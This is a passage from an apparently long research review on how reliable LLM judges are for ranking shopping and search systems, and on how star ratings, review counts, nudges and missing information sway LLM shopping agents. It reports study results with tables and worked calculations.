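Every judge put the GPT-5 agent first. The study describes the ranking as consistent, but the lower places change. Kimi-K2 put Qwen3-Max second, and only the GPT-5 judge put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen3-Max. The average correlation between the judges' scores, 0.95, mostly reflects the GPT-5 agent's large lead. Between the GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 judges, the correlation is 0.92 with all four agents but 0.10 without the GPT-5 agent. With only 200 test tasks, though, gaps of a point or two mean little under any judge.

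Outside shopping, the results also depend on how close the systems are. The three judges in *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants anticipate needs, agreed only moderately on individual labels (kappas of 0.35 to 0.46). Their rankings of the assistants were more alike (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89).

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found less stable rankings on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet models, acting as judges, disagreed about the order of 18% to 29% of pairs of chatbots, although answers that were cut off may have contributed. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, the judges' rankings were much closer to one another.

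Human graders can change a ranking too. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, the system in third place out of fifteen dropped to ninth when the ranking used one human annotator's labels. That annotator had skipped 99 of the query–document pairs, which may partly explain the drop.

Large errors in individual labels can leave a ranking unchanged. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero (2026) had a model predict how many stars people gave to films. Given each person's rating history and a written summary of their taste, the model was off by 0.91 stars on average. Yet ranking film recommenders by NDCG produced exactly the same order with the predicted ratings as with the real ones.

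### Checking a judge's errors in both directions

A stable order is more reassuring if the judge also makes few errors. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) looked for wrong rejections and wrong acceptances in a benchmark of 662 shopping tasks. Each task has a target product known to meet every requirement, so any rejection of it is an error. Seven agents recommended the target a total of 1,755 times, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrongly failed it on some requirement four times, at most once for any agent.

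Du and colleagues looked for wrong acceptances in the 17 cases where the judge had approved a different product from the GPT-5.4 agent. They checked all 161 requirements against the catalogue and reviews, and every product qualified. With only 17 cases, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%.

This judge's task was easier than that of Etsy's judge. Du and colleagues set each requirement in code, for example that the colour must be black, before a language model wrote any of the task's text. The judge only had to check that value. The target also met the requirements according to the catalogue, so there was no gap in the evidence like the one involving the tumbler's dropdown menu. The check for wrong rejections covers only targets. If an agent found a different product that met every requirement and the judge rejected it, these figures would not include the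 error.

### An Amazon judge and a live test

In *SAER*, Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's choice between two recommendation algorithms with what customers clicked on. Amazon can test an algorithm on live customers, but that takes weeks, so the team wanted a quicker way to decide which algorithms are worth testing.

The two algorithms recommended beauty products. The co-occurrence algorithm picks products that other customers often bought together, so someone who bought a curling iron might get a heat-protection spray. The embedding algorithm picks products with similar descriptions, so it would often suggest more curling irons. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received six months of a customer's purchases, the customer's recent searches and clicks, and a list of ten recommendations. It labelled the list a good, partial or poor match.

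Two developers graded the same lists for 200 customers, using the same guidelines as the judge. Their labels agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.38. Where the labels differed, Liu and colleagues used the harsher one, and the judge agreed with the resulting labels at 0.58. The study does not report the judge's agreement with each developer separately, which would be a fairer comparison, so these figures don't show that the judge grades better than a developer.

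The judge also made two direct comparisons of the lists for each customer, with the order reversed the second time, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. It preferred co-occurrence for 51.5% of customers and embedding for 33%. The developers agreed on co-occurrence for 26% and on embedding for 16%, and the rest were ties or disagreements. When the developers agreed on a winner, the judge chose the same one 82.1% of the time. The kappa between the developers on these comparisons was only 0.13, so individual verdicts were very noisy, but the developers' totals also favoured co-occurrence.

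Liu and colleagues tested whether the judge was responding to the customer's history by having it choose between that customer's real recommendations and a list made for someone else.

| Grader | Chose the customer's own list |
|---|---|
| Judge asked only which list is better | 74% |
| Judge with a detailed five-part rubric | 88% |
| Judge with the final prompt, including worked examples | 91% |
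| Developer A | 78% |
| Developer B | 73% |

The judge improved a lot with some guidance. The difference between 88% and 91% is three cases in 100 and could easily be chance. This test would also miss a preference for popular products, because another customer's list probably contains about as many of them.

Amazon then ran both algorithms for four weeks, with more than 10 million impressions. Customers clicked on 0.619% of recommendations from the co-occurrence algorithm, which the judge had preferred, and 0.523% of those from the embedding algorithm, a relative difference of 18.4%. The judge's evaluation had taken about 30 minutes and cost $28.

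This is good evidence that customers clicked more on co-occurrence recommendations, but weak evidence that the judge can predict clicks, because a coin toss would have picked the winner of two algorithms half the time. Liu and colleagues make much the same point and add that the judge and the customers may have preferred the same algorithm for different reasons. Perhaps the judge valued useful combinations of products while customers liked visual variety or familiar items. The study also covers a single product category, the judge received only text, and the two algorithms were very different. Teams often choose between two settings of the same algorithm, where a small bias matters more.

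Liu and colleagues also report that the judge is too generous to lists of similar items. It rated 10.5% of the embedding lists poor, while the developers rated 17.5% and 18% poor. However, it was about as lenient with co-occurrence lists (5.5%, compared with 12% and 12.5%), so these figures alone don't establish a special preference for similar items. If the bias is real, it favoured the algorithm that lost. The judge still picked the winner, but the bias could have changed the result of a closer contest.

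### Judges that are wrong in the same places

When several judges agree on an order, they may all be right, but they may also share a bias, since judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with two typed decision models, which are cheaper and return probabilities instead of text. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

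Rao and Callison-Burch then checked how the LLM judges had graded the items behind 84 of the most confident errors by one decision model, Jev. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges had erred independently, about 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated it. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors almost as often. Taking the median verdict of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that a majority of five judges did no better than the best one.

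Some of these shared errors may be problems with the human labels. Human raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several human ratings. The judges may also have lacked grading conventions that the raters knew. Most of the judges graded lower than people did, which would not change a ranking if they lowered every system's scores by the same amount.

The prompt in *Shopping Companion* could lead all five judges to make the same error, because it tells them to answer "no" if any wanted feature is missing or unclear. If a shopper wanted a green tumbler and the product data omitted the green version, all five would have to reject it, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

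A related problem occurs when a judge detects a defect but has no category for scoring it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge scored simulated conversations on whether the agent understood the request, used a tone that suited the brand, and personalised the service. The judge could also note suspected bugs, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems, and in 113 of the 114 cases it marked the agent down for brand voice.

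None of these notes affected the final pass-or-fail result, because the program that produced it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. All 220 conversations passed. An earlier batch of 100 conversations also passed in full, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in it. If two versions of the agent both score 100%, you can't tell from their scores which one mishandles more orders. A better judge model would not help as long as the program doesn't use what the judge writes. The simulated conversations contained an unusual number of difficult situations, so problems may be rarer with real customers.

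### Two rankers with only relevant results

A judge's errors cancel in a comparison if they affect both systems equally. Suppose two rankers each return ten relevant items for a query. Two of ranker A's items have no reviews, and six of ranker B's have none. The judge gives each relevant item a 1, except that it gives an unreviewed item a 0 with probability 0.3.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
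| Relevant items | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unreviewed items | 2 | 6 |
| Correct score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge's expected score | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The expected scores are $1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$ and $1 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.82$. The rankers are equally good, so the whole gap of 0.12 comes from the judge.

Using more queries doesn't shrink this gap. If the cuts are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.13 on one query, so B will sometimes beat A. Over 1,000 queries, the standard error falls to 0.004, making the gap about 29 times its standard error. A would then appear better in a significance test, with a very small p-value.

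Changing the judge may not help either. A judge that cuts unreviewed items with probability 0.1 would give the rankers 0.98 and 0.94. As in *ShoppingComp*, the two judges would give different scores but the same order, and here that order is wrong.

More generally, let $R$ be the true share of relevant results, $u$ the share that are relevant but unreviewed, and $d$ the probability that the judge cuts such an item. The expected score is

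$$S = R - d\,u,$$

so the bias adds $d(u_B - u_A)$ to A's lead. The judge picks the wrong ranker if B is truly better by less than that amount. If one of A's reviewed items were irrelevant, for example, A's correct score would be 0.90 and its judged score 0.84, still above B's 0.82.

If both rankers return the same proportion $u$ of unreviewed items, the bias disappears from the comparison, as it did for Etsy queries whose pages shared the same misgraded listing. Two shopping agents that search the same catalogue may have roughly equal values of $u$. A search change meant to help new listings is unlikely to keep $u$ the same, because it works by raising it.

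*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of text search, found something similar. People rated "oracle" rankers, which use the human relevance labels, above rankers built on language models, but LLM judges put every ranker built on a language model above the oracles. Because their bias favoured one whole class of system, averaging could not cancel it out.

### Choosing and training systems by the judge's score

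The bias matters more when a team relies more heavily on the judge to pick a system. Suppose the true scores of many candidate rankers vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the judge's penalty for unreviewed items varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.04, and both follow a bell curve. The top-scoring ranker will then have a penalty about 0.05 smaller than average if there are 10 candidates, and about 0.10 smaller if there are 1,000. In both cases, 64% of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate comes from the lighter penalty, and the rest comes from better results.

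Training a ranker on the judge's grades can make the results worse. A relevant item without reviews gets an expected grade of 0.7, while a reviewed item with an 80% chance of being relevant gets 0.8, so training leads the ranker to rank the reviewed item higher. If ranker B replaces all six of its unreviewed items with reviewed items like this one, its judged score rises from 0.82 to 0.88, while the true share of relevant results falls from 1.00 to 0.88.

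Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects more generally to using a model's labels as the correct answers, because no system can then score higher than the model itself. A ranker that handled unreviewed books better than the judge would lose points whenever it was right and the judge was wrong.

This error mostly hurts new sellers and new items. In the example, ranker B fills six of its ten places with established products that match the query less reliably. The sellers who lose those places probably don't know that a judge was involved, and they can't easily escape the penalty, because fewer views mean fewer reviews. Random errors would affect different listings each time, but this one affects the same listings until they have reviews, and the shop's average score can rise the whole time.

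### Compared with clicks and ratings

A shop that stops using its LLM judge may go back to clicks, purchases or ratings, which can penalize new items more. Suppose the shop counts an item as relevant only if someone has bought it after a similar search, and that this has happened for all the reviewed items in the example and none of the unreviewed ones. Ranker A would then score 0.8 and ranker B 0.4, a gap of 0.4, compared with 0.12 under the biased judge.

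Researchers usually test film recommenders on people's existing ratings, and count unrated films as irrelevant. This favours recommenders that stick to popular films. To test whether a language model's labels reduce this bias, Otero had Llama 4 Scout fill in the missing labels. Otero then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the recommenders' scores followed the popularity of the films they recommended. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

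On MovieLens, a large set of film ratings, τ fell by about 0.2 when the model received both a person's rating history and a summary of their taste. A fall of that size is equivalent to about a tenth of the recommender pairs changing order. τ fell by 0.12 to 0.15 with the summary alone. With the history alone, the change ranged from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.04, depending on the metric and on whether the model's labels replaced all the human ratings or only filled gaps. Otero suggests that a list of well-known films leads the model to favour other well-known films.

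The results were different on Goodbooks, a dataset limited to 10,000 popular books. The link with popularity strengthened by 0.02 to 0.18 in all six conditions when measured by NDCG. When measured by average precision, another ranking score, it changed little and mostly weakened slightly. The catalogue contains only popular books, so the model's new labels can't give credit to obscure ones.

So a model's labels can be less tied to popularity than logged behaviour is, at least when the catalogue includes obscure items and the prompt describes the person's taste. It is less clear whether the new labels are more accurate, because nobody had rated the films and books that the model filled in. The experiment also didn't test judges that are given an item's star rating or review count, so a judge could be less tied to popularity than click data is and still mark down the McFadden books.

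## How much ratings and review counts change what models choose

Several research groups have built test shops in which they can edit a listing's price, star rating or sales claims and record whether a language model still picks it. The models act as shopping agents asked to find something good, so it is reasonable for them to give some weight to a high rating. The open questions are how large the effect of ratings is, whether it is larger than the effect on people, and whether it persists when the user asks for something specific.

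### ACES and its choice model

The best-controlled of these shops is ACES, from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). Its results page shows eight real Amazon products from one category, such as toothpaste or washing machines. The model receives a screenshot of the page and a request to buy a good product for someone with no particular requirements.

The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. In each version, they shuffled the products, changed every price, rating and review count by a random amount, and assigned badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because these changes were random, the effect of ratings on the models' choices can be separated from the products' other merits. The analysis used between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

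To estimate the effect of each field, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how a buyer chooses among several options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score, called its utility:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_r\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + b_{ij} + \theta_j.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ covers position and badges, and $\theta_j$ covers everything that stays the same about the product, such as its brand. The logarithm means that going from 50 reviews to 100 has the same effect as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The buyer adds some random noise to each utility and picks the product with the highest total. With the usual assumption about the noise, the chance of buying product $j$ is

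$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the $\beta$ values that make the recorded purchases most likely. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rating coefficient $\beta_r$ is 4.913, with a standard error of 0.218. An extra tenth of a star therefore adds 0.4913 to a product's utility and multiplies $e^V$ by $e^{0.4913} \approx 1.63$. If the product had a 10% chance of being bought, its new chance is

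$$\frac{0.10 \times 1.63}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 1.63} \approx 0.154.$$

So an extra tenth of a star raises its share from 10% to 15.4% (95% confidence interval about 14.8% to 15.9%). The table gives the same calculation for the other models and fields, followed by the price rise that would cancel each gain.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars: share rises from 10% to | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
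| Twice as many reviews: share rises from 10% to | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge: share rises from 10% to | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that cancels 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Price rise that cancels twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

For all three models, raising the rating by a tenth of a star affects choices about as much as tripling the number of reviews. GPT-4.1 puts far more weight on ratings and review counts than the other two. Its price coefficient is almost the same as Claude's, so less randomness in its choices alone doesn't explain the difference.

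The models still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" badge when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of product data, such as a shop might give automated buyers.

### When only the rating differs

Another ACES experiment suggests that the utility added by an extra tenth of a star depends on what else is on the page, whereas the formula treats it as constant. The researchers showed each model eight copies of the same product, identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher.

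| Model | Chose the better-rated copy | Predicted by the formula, ignoring position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |

A small difference in ratings is one consideration among many on an ordinary page, but it nearly decides the choice when the products are otherwise alike. The coefficients are therefore a fair summary for pages of varied products, but they understate the effect of ratings between close substitutes.

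Older models often missed the better copy. GPT-4o chose it only 28% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 43%, compared with 12.5% for random picking. Some explanations for wrong choices treated all the products as identical, so the model had apparently not noticed the difference. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the better copy 93% of the time, more often than its successor did.

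### What matching does in ABxLab

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested many more models on a simpler choice. Their system, ABxLab, edits each web page before the agent receives it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must add one of the products to the cart. Across all the experiments, 17 models completed over 80,000 trials.

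The main experiment used 50 pairs of similar products, with ratings at most half a star apart and prices at most 50% apart. In two thirds of the trials, one of the two product pages contained a nudge, a short persuasive line such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people split the same 1,500 choices, 50 each.

Cherep and colleagues then repeated the experiment with matched products, which had identical values in certain fields so that those fields could not decide the choice. They first selected new pairs with equal ratings, then edited those pairs' pages to make the prices equal too. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen. The medians are calculated from the published results for all 17 models.

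| Advantage | Median model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 48.8 | 33.8 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 64.7 | 5.0 |
| Lower price | 24.2 | 31.9 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 9.4 |
| Lower price, ratings matched | 53.1 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 20.4 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Nudge | 8.8 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Nudge, ratings matched | 20.7 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 43.8 | 2.4 | not tested |
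| Nudge, ratings and prices matched | 38.5 | 62.1 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 9.7 | not tested |

Price affects most models' choices much more when ratings are equal, and nudges affect them most when prices are equal too. Cherep and colleagues take this as a sign that the models compare ratings first, then price if the ratings tie, then other cues if the prices also tie.

Ordinary weighing of all the fields would also produce some of this pattern. Suppose a nudge always adds one unit of utility. If two products are otherwise equal, the nudge raises one product's chance of being bought by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. If that product starts three units behind because of a worse rating, the same nudge raises its chance by only 7 points, from 5% to 12%. The rise in the table therefore doesn't prove that the models follow rules. The eight-copies test in ACES is better evidence for something rule-like, because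 the weighing formula predicted a much smaller effect than the test found.

When the researchers equalised the prices, the originally cheaper product no longer had a significant advantage with any model, so the models had evidently responded to the displayed price and not to some other feature of cheap products. ABxLab has no such check for ratings. The original pairs used the products' own ratings, so the higher-rated product may also have had a better description. ACES randomised the ratings and is therefore stronger evidence of their effect, though for only three models.

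### Whether people rely on ratings less

The human figures in ABxLab come from a small sample, and neither the rating effect nor the price effect was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the 9.4-point price effect must therefore reach at least 19 points, and the 5-point rating effect is probably just as uncertain. GPT-4o Mini's rating effect on the same pairs was 20.6 points and barely significant, which implies a standard error of 8 to 10 points. If the human rating estimate has the same standard error, the true effect of ratings on people could be a little over 20 points.

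Even so, 14 of the 17 models had rating effects of 34 points or more. Most models seem to rely on star ratings more than people do when comparing two similar products.

Sales data also suggest that models respond more strongly to ratings than human shoppers do. Cherep and colleagues cite a field study of the furniture shop Wayfair, in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. In ACES, an extra tenth of a star raised a product's share from 10% to at least 15.4%, a rise of more than 50%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Wayfair shoppers can compare far more products and look at far more than the stars. But the models' response to price in ACES was broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers, which makes the artificial setting a less likely explanation for the gap on ratings.

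Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension, but nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did in the original pairs. The large nudge effects appear after matching, and no people took part in those conditions.

That gap matters because people may also respond strongly when little else separates two products. In the phone-case experiment by Heck and colleagues, more than 80% of participants chose the case with about six times as many reviews when the ratings were equal. The ACES coefficients imply that, given two products that differ only by the same ratio of reviews, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one with more reviews 68% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and GPT-4.1 79%. The models' real rates are probably higher, because the formula understates effects between near-identical products. Even so, there is no good evidence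 that models give review counts more weight than people do, though there is evidence that they do this with star ratings.

### Pricing a popularity claim

A choice rate cannot go above 100%, so it stops distinguishing between cues once a model picks the favoured product nearly every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this ceiling by raising the favoured product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The paper calls the price difference at that point the cue's price-equivalent. The study ran 113,472 trials across seven language models, with GPT-4o as the main model.

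In one trial, GPT-4o compared two nearly identical headphones. Both cost $129.99 and had 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, but one description ended with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with this sentence in all 144 trials across six such pairs of products. The researchers then raised that product's price to 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26% above the other's.

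They find the halfway point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest steps. If the product had won 55% of choices at 12% and 22% at 18% (invented figures), the halfway point would be

$$12 + 6 \times \frac{55-50}{55-22} \approx 12.9\%.$$

The actual estimate is also 12.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 17.1%. On headphones that cost $129.99, a shopper who followed GPT-4o's advice could pay about $17 extra because of one sentence. The estimate is less reliable than the interval suggests, because it ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs of headphones and changed by up to 8 percentage points when the researchers reworded the question.

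The price matters because almost any extra line can apparently break a tie. GPT-4o also chose a product nearly every time when its description included a neutral control sentence about a serial number printed on the housing, but a 2% price difference was enough to cancel this advantage. None of ABxLab's ten nudges was a neutral sentence, so some of the large nudge effects in its fully matched pairs could have the same cause.

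Claims about customer numbers are the closest thing to review counts in this study:

| Sentence added to the description | Price-equivalent for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% |

The jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers may be due more to the words "best-selling" than to the number. The two products in a pair always had the same star rating and the same number of ratings, so the study doesn't measure how much an extra star or review changes what models choose.

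The "10,000 customers" sentence made up for a 13.4% higher price with Llama 3.3 70B but only a 1.8% higher price with Claude Sonnet. Those two models and GPT-4o almost never picked the more expensive of two identical products when the prices differed by 10%, so the gap between Llama and Claude reflects how strongly the sentence affects their choices. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, still preferred the product with the sentence at more than double the price. But it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, so its high figure mostly reflects low sensitivity to price. A price-equivalent is roughly the cue's effect on the model's choices divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so a large one can come from a strong effect or from low sensitivity.

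### Changes in newer models

ABxLab included several generations of OpenAI's models, which makes it possible to see how the effect of a higher rating changed, again in percentage points on the original pairs:

| Size | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.8 | 43.2 | 61.8 |
| Mini | 20.6 | 65.6 | 73.8 |
| Nano | no such model | 2.9 | 36.6 |

The rating effect grew with each generation at every model size. Standard errors were around ten points, so any single step could be partly noise, but all five steps are unlikely to have gone in the same direction by chance alone. o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the largest rating effects, at 77.6 and 81.2 points. More capable models may be better at finding the rating and using it consistently.

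The effect of nudges fell instead, from about 31 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5 on the original pairs. But when ratings and prices were equal, a nudge still raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 53 points. GPT-5 seems better than GPT-4o at putting ratings ahead of slogans, though slogans still influence its choices.

These estimates stop at GPT-5, which several later models have replaced. A more recent poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, extends ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and reports that models still prefer cheaper, higher-rated and more-reviewed products. This finding doesn't show whether these preferences have grown stronger.

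Persuasive writing also still influences newer models. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (2026) introduces FramingBench, which tests whether the wording of product comparison articles changes how models rank the products. The researchers rewrote articles using 19 techniques from advertising and communication research while keeping the product specifications the same. The rankings of all seven models changed, including those of GPT-5.4, and one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. FramingBench doesn't vary star ratings, so it doesn't measure how much newer models rely on reviews.

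A model's settings can matter as well as which model it is. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with human field data over 7,000 shopping sessions. A product's position on the page affected the models' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less. Wadi and Ma suggest that the information displayed about a product may matter more to an AI shopper than its position. If so, more reasoning could reduce position bias while leaving ratings just as influential, or more so, as with o3 and o4-mini.

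### When the user states a requirement

In the ACES and ABxLab results so far, the user gave no specific requirements. Allouah and colleagues also ran trials in which the user named a colour, a brand or a budget and only one of the eight products qualified. All seven models always chose the right brand. The four OpenAI and Google models also made no mistakes on colour or budget. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the wrong colour in 13.5% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.8%.

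In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave six models a sentence about which cues the user trusts, such as "The user values highly-rated products" or one saying that the user gives little weight to other customers' opinions. The stated preference dominated the choice. When the user distrusted expert recommendations, for example, nudges citing experts lost nearly all their effect. The models treated these preferences as all-or-nothing, even though a person who says they are on a tight budget would usually still pay a dollar more for a much better product.

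Some instructions work less well. In ACES, telling the models to ignore a product's position barely reduced the position effect, but telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less drawn to the "Overall Pick" badge. Models may find it easier to follow a positive criterion than to disregard something they have already processed. FramingBench offers some support for this, since evaluation criteria stated by the user protected rankings better than standard defences against malicious text did.

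In a shopping experiment by Tang and colleagues, a high sales figure made models more likely to pick a product that lacked a requested feature. This is the main evidence that an explicit requirement does not completely override popularity. Allouah and colleagues, by contrast, tested a single, visible requirement and did not deliberately make the wrong products look popular. An explicit requirement therefore seems to override ordinary differences in ratings most of the time, but a strong sign of popularity can still lead models to pick a wrong product that almost meets the request.

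### From choosing a product to grading one

An agent that picks a 4.6-star kettle over a similar 4.3-star one has chosen correctly, so a 49-point rating effect is not a 49% error rate. A relevance judge has a different instruction and usually grades each kettle on its own. An extra tenth of a star could decide a close choice between two kettles without changing either one's label. The experiments show that ratings and review counts can strongly influence a model, but we can't calculate from a choice probability what share of relevance labels a judge gets wrong.

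The experiments also exclude the kinds of listing that Etsy's judge misgraded. Cherep and colleagues removed products without ratings and products with several options before forming pairs. Every product card in Buecheler and colleagues' study had a star rating and a rating count. The ACES formula uses the logarithm of the number of reviews, which is undefined at zero, so it makes no prediction for listings without reviews, such as the Freida McFadden books. A model that prefers 500 reviews to 50 might treat a listing with none as average, suspicious or unknown.

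## When missing information is treated as a negative

A judge that receives no information about a product's colour still has to grade the product. It can treat the missing information as a "no", as the Etsy judge did with the green tumbler, or leave the question open. Missing information is sometimes good evidence for a "no", and the evidence is stronger when the text would have been more likely to mention the fact if it were true.

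### When silence is evidence

Suppose that 40% of the tumblers on a site come in green, and that sellers never claim green falsely. Let $m$ be the chance that the judge's text mentions green when the tumbler does come in green. If the text doesn't mention it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.4\,(1-m)}{0.4\,(1-m)+0.6}.$$

If $m$ is 30%, silence leaves a 32% chance of green. If $m$ is 95%, it leaves about 3%.

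Out of 100 such tumblers, 40 come in green. If $m$ is 30%, the text doesn't mention green for 28 of those 40, or for any of the 60 that don't come in green. "Not green" is then the best single guess when the text doesn't mention green, and a judge that always guessed it would be right for 60 of those 88 tumblers. But it would mark down 70% of the tumblers the shopper wanted. If $m$ is 95%, it would mark down only two of the 40.

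The value of $m$ depends on the program that prepares the text as well as on the seller. Suppose 95% of sellers with green tumblers list the colour somewhere on the page, but two thirds of those list it only in a dropdown menu. A person who checks the whole page and finds no mention of green can be nearly certain that the tumbler doesn't come in green. For a judge whose text leaves out the menu, $m$ is about 32%, so the same tumbler still has a 31% chance of coming in green.

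How strongly an omission should count against an item also depends on the listing's wording. "Available in white, black and rose" looks like a full list and nearly rules out green. The title "white wine tumbler" is weaker evidence against green, because a seller with six colours may name only the one in the photograph.

### Why silence can signal poor quality

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, gave a reason to treat silence as a bad sign. In a simple example, products have verified quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can publish the score for free or keep it private. If nobody published, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would publish. The remaining products would average 2, so sellers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also publish. Only sellers with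 a 1 gain nothing by publishing, so buyers can treat a missing score as a 1.

People don't fully reason this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence. The Etsy judge made the opposite mistake and counted the book listing's lack of reviews too heavily against it.

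The economic argument assumes that the seller has the information, can publish it cheaply and credibly, and is known to have it. A new listing fails the first condition, because its seller has no reviews to disclose. Suppose half of the products in the example are too new to have a score, and new products are as good as the rest on average. Sellers with a 1 or 2 can now hide among them, and the silent products average

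$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.5+0.1+0.1} \approx 2.6.$$

A seller with a 3 would still publish, so the process stops there. Silence now means "slightly below average" instead of "worst possible".

Reviews usually leave even less room for hiding, because the site publishes them and the seller can't choose to withhold the bad ones. The silent products are then simply the unscored ones, and they average 3. (A listing that has gone five years without a review is more suspicious, since it has probably sold little.)

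The argument fits colours better than reviews. A seller who offers green knows it, can mention it for free and wants shoppers to find out. The tumbler's seller did disclose the colour, but in a menu that the program could not read.

### A test with the same facts and different completeness

A model has to judge how complete a text is to draw the right conclusion from what the text leaves out. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built the CROWN-QA benchmark to test this, though it covers question answering rather than product grading.

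Every question asks about something that the text doesn't mention, and the model must answer "no" or "unknown". Let $S(q)$ be everything the question asks about and $S(E)$ everything the text claims to cover. "No" is correct only if the text is complete for $S(E)$ and

$$S(q) \subseteq S(E).$$

One question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The question comes with two versions of a text, and both list the same three titles, none containing that phrase. The answer is "no" when the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings and "unknown" when it comes from a "highlights digest".

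The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 such pairs, covering student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. In half of them, the incomplete version is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete for a scope narrower than the question's, such as a full index of the main track when the question covers all tracks.

Over-closure means concluding that something is false because an incomplete text doesn't mention it. Under-closure is the opposite error, answering "unknown" when a complete text justifies a "no". Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with seven prompts. Each cell shows the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in percent.

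| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the rule | 37 / 22 | 76 / 1 | 41 / 12 |
| Rule explained | 27 / 13 | 45 / 5 | 13 / 20 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 25 / 5 | 12 / 8 |
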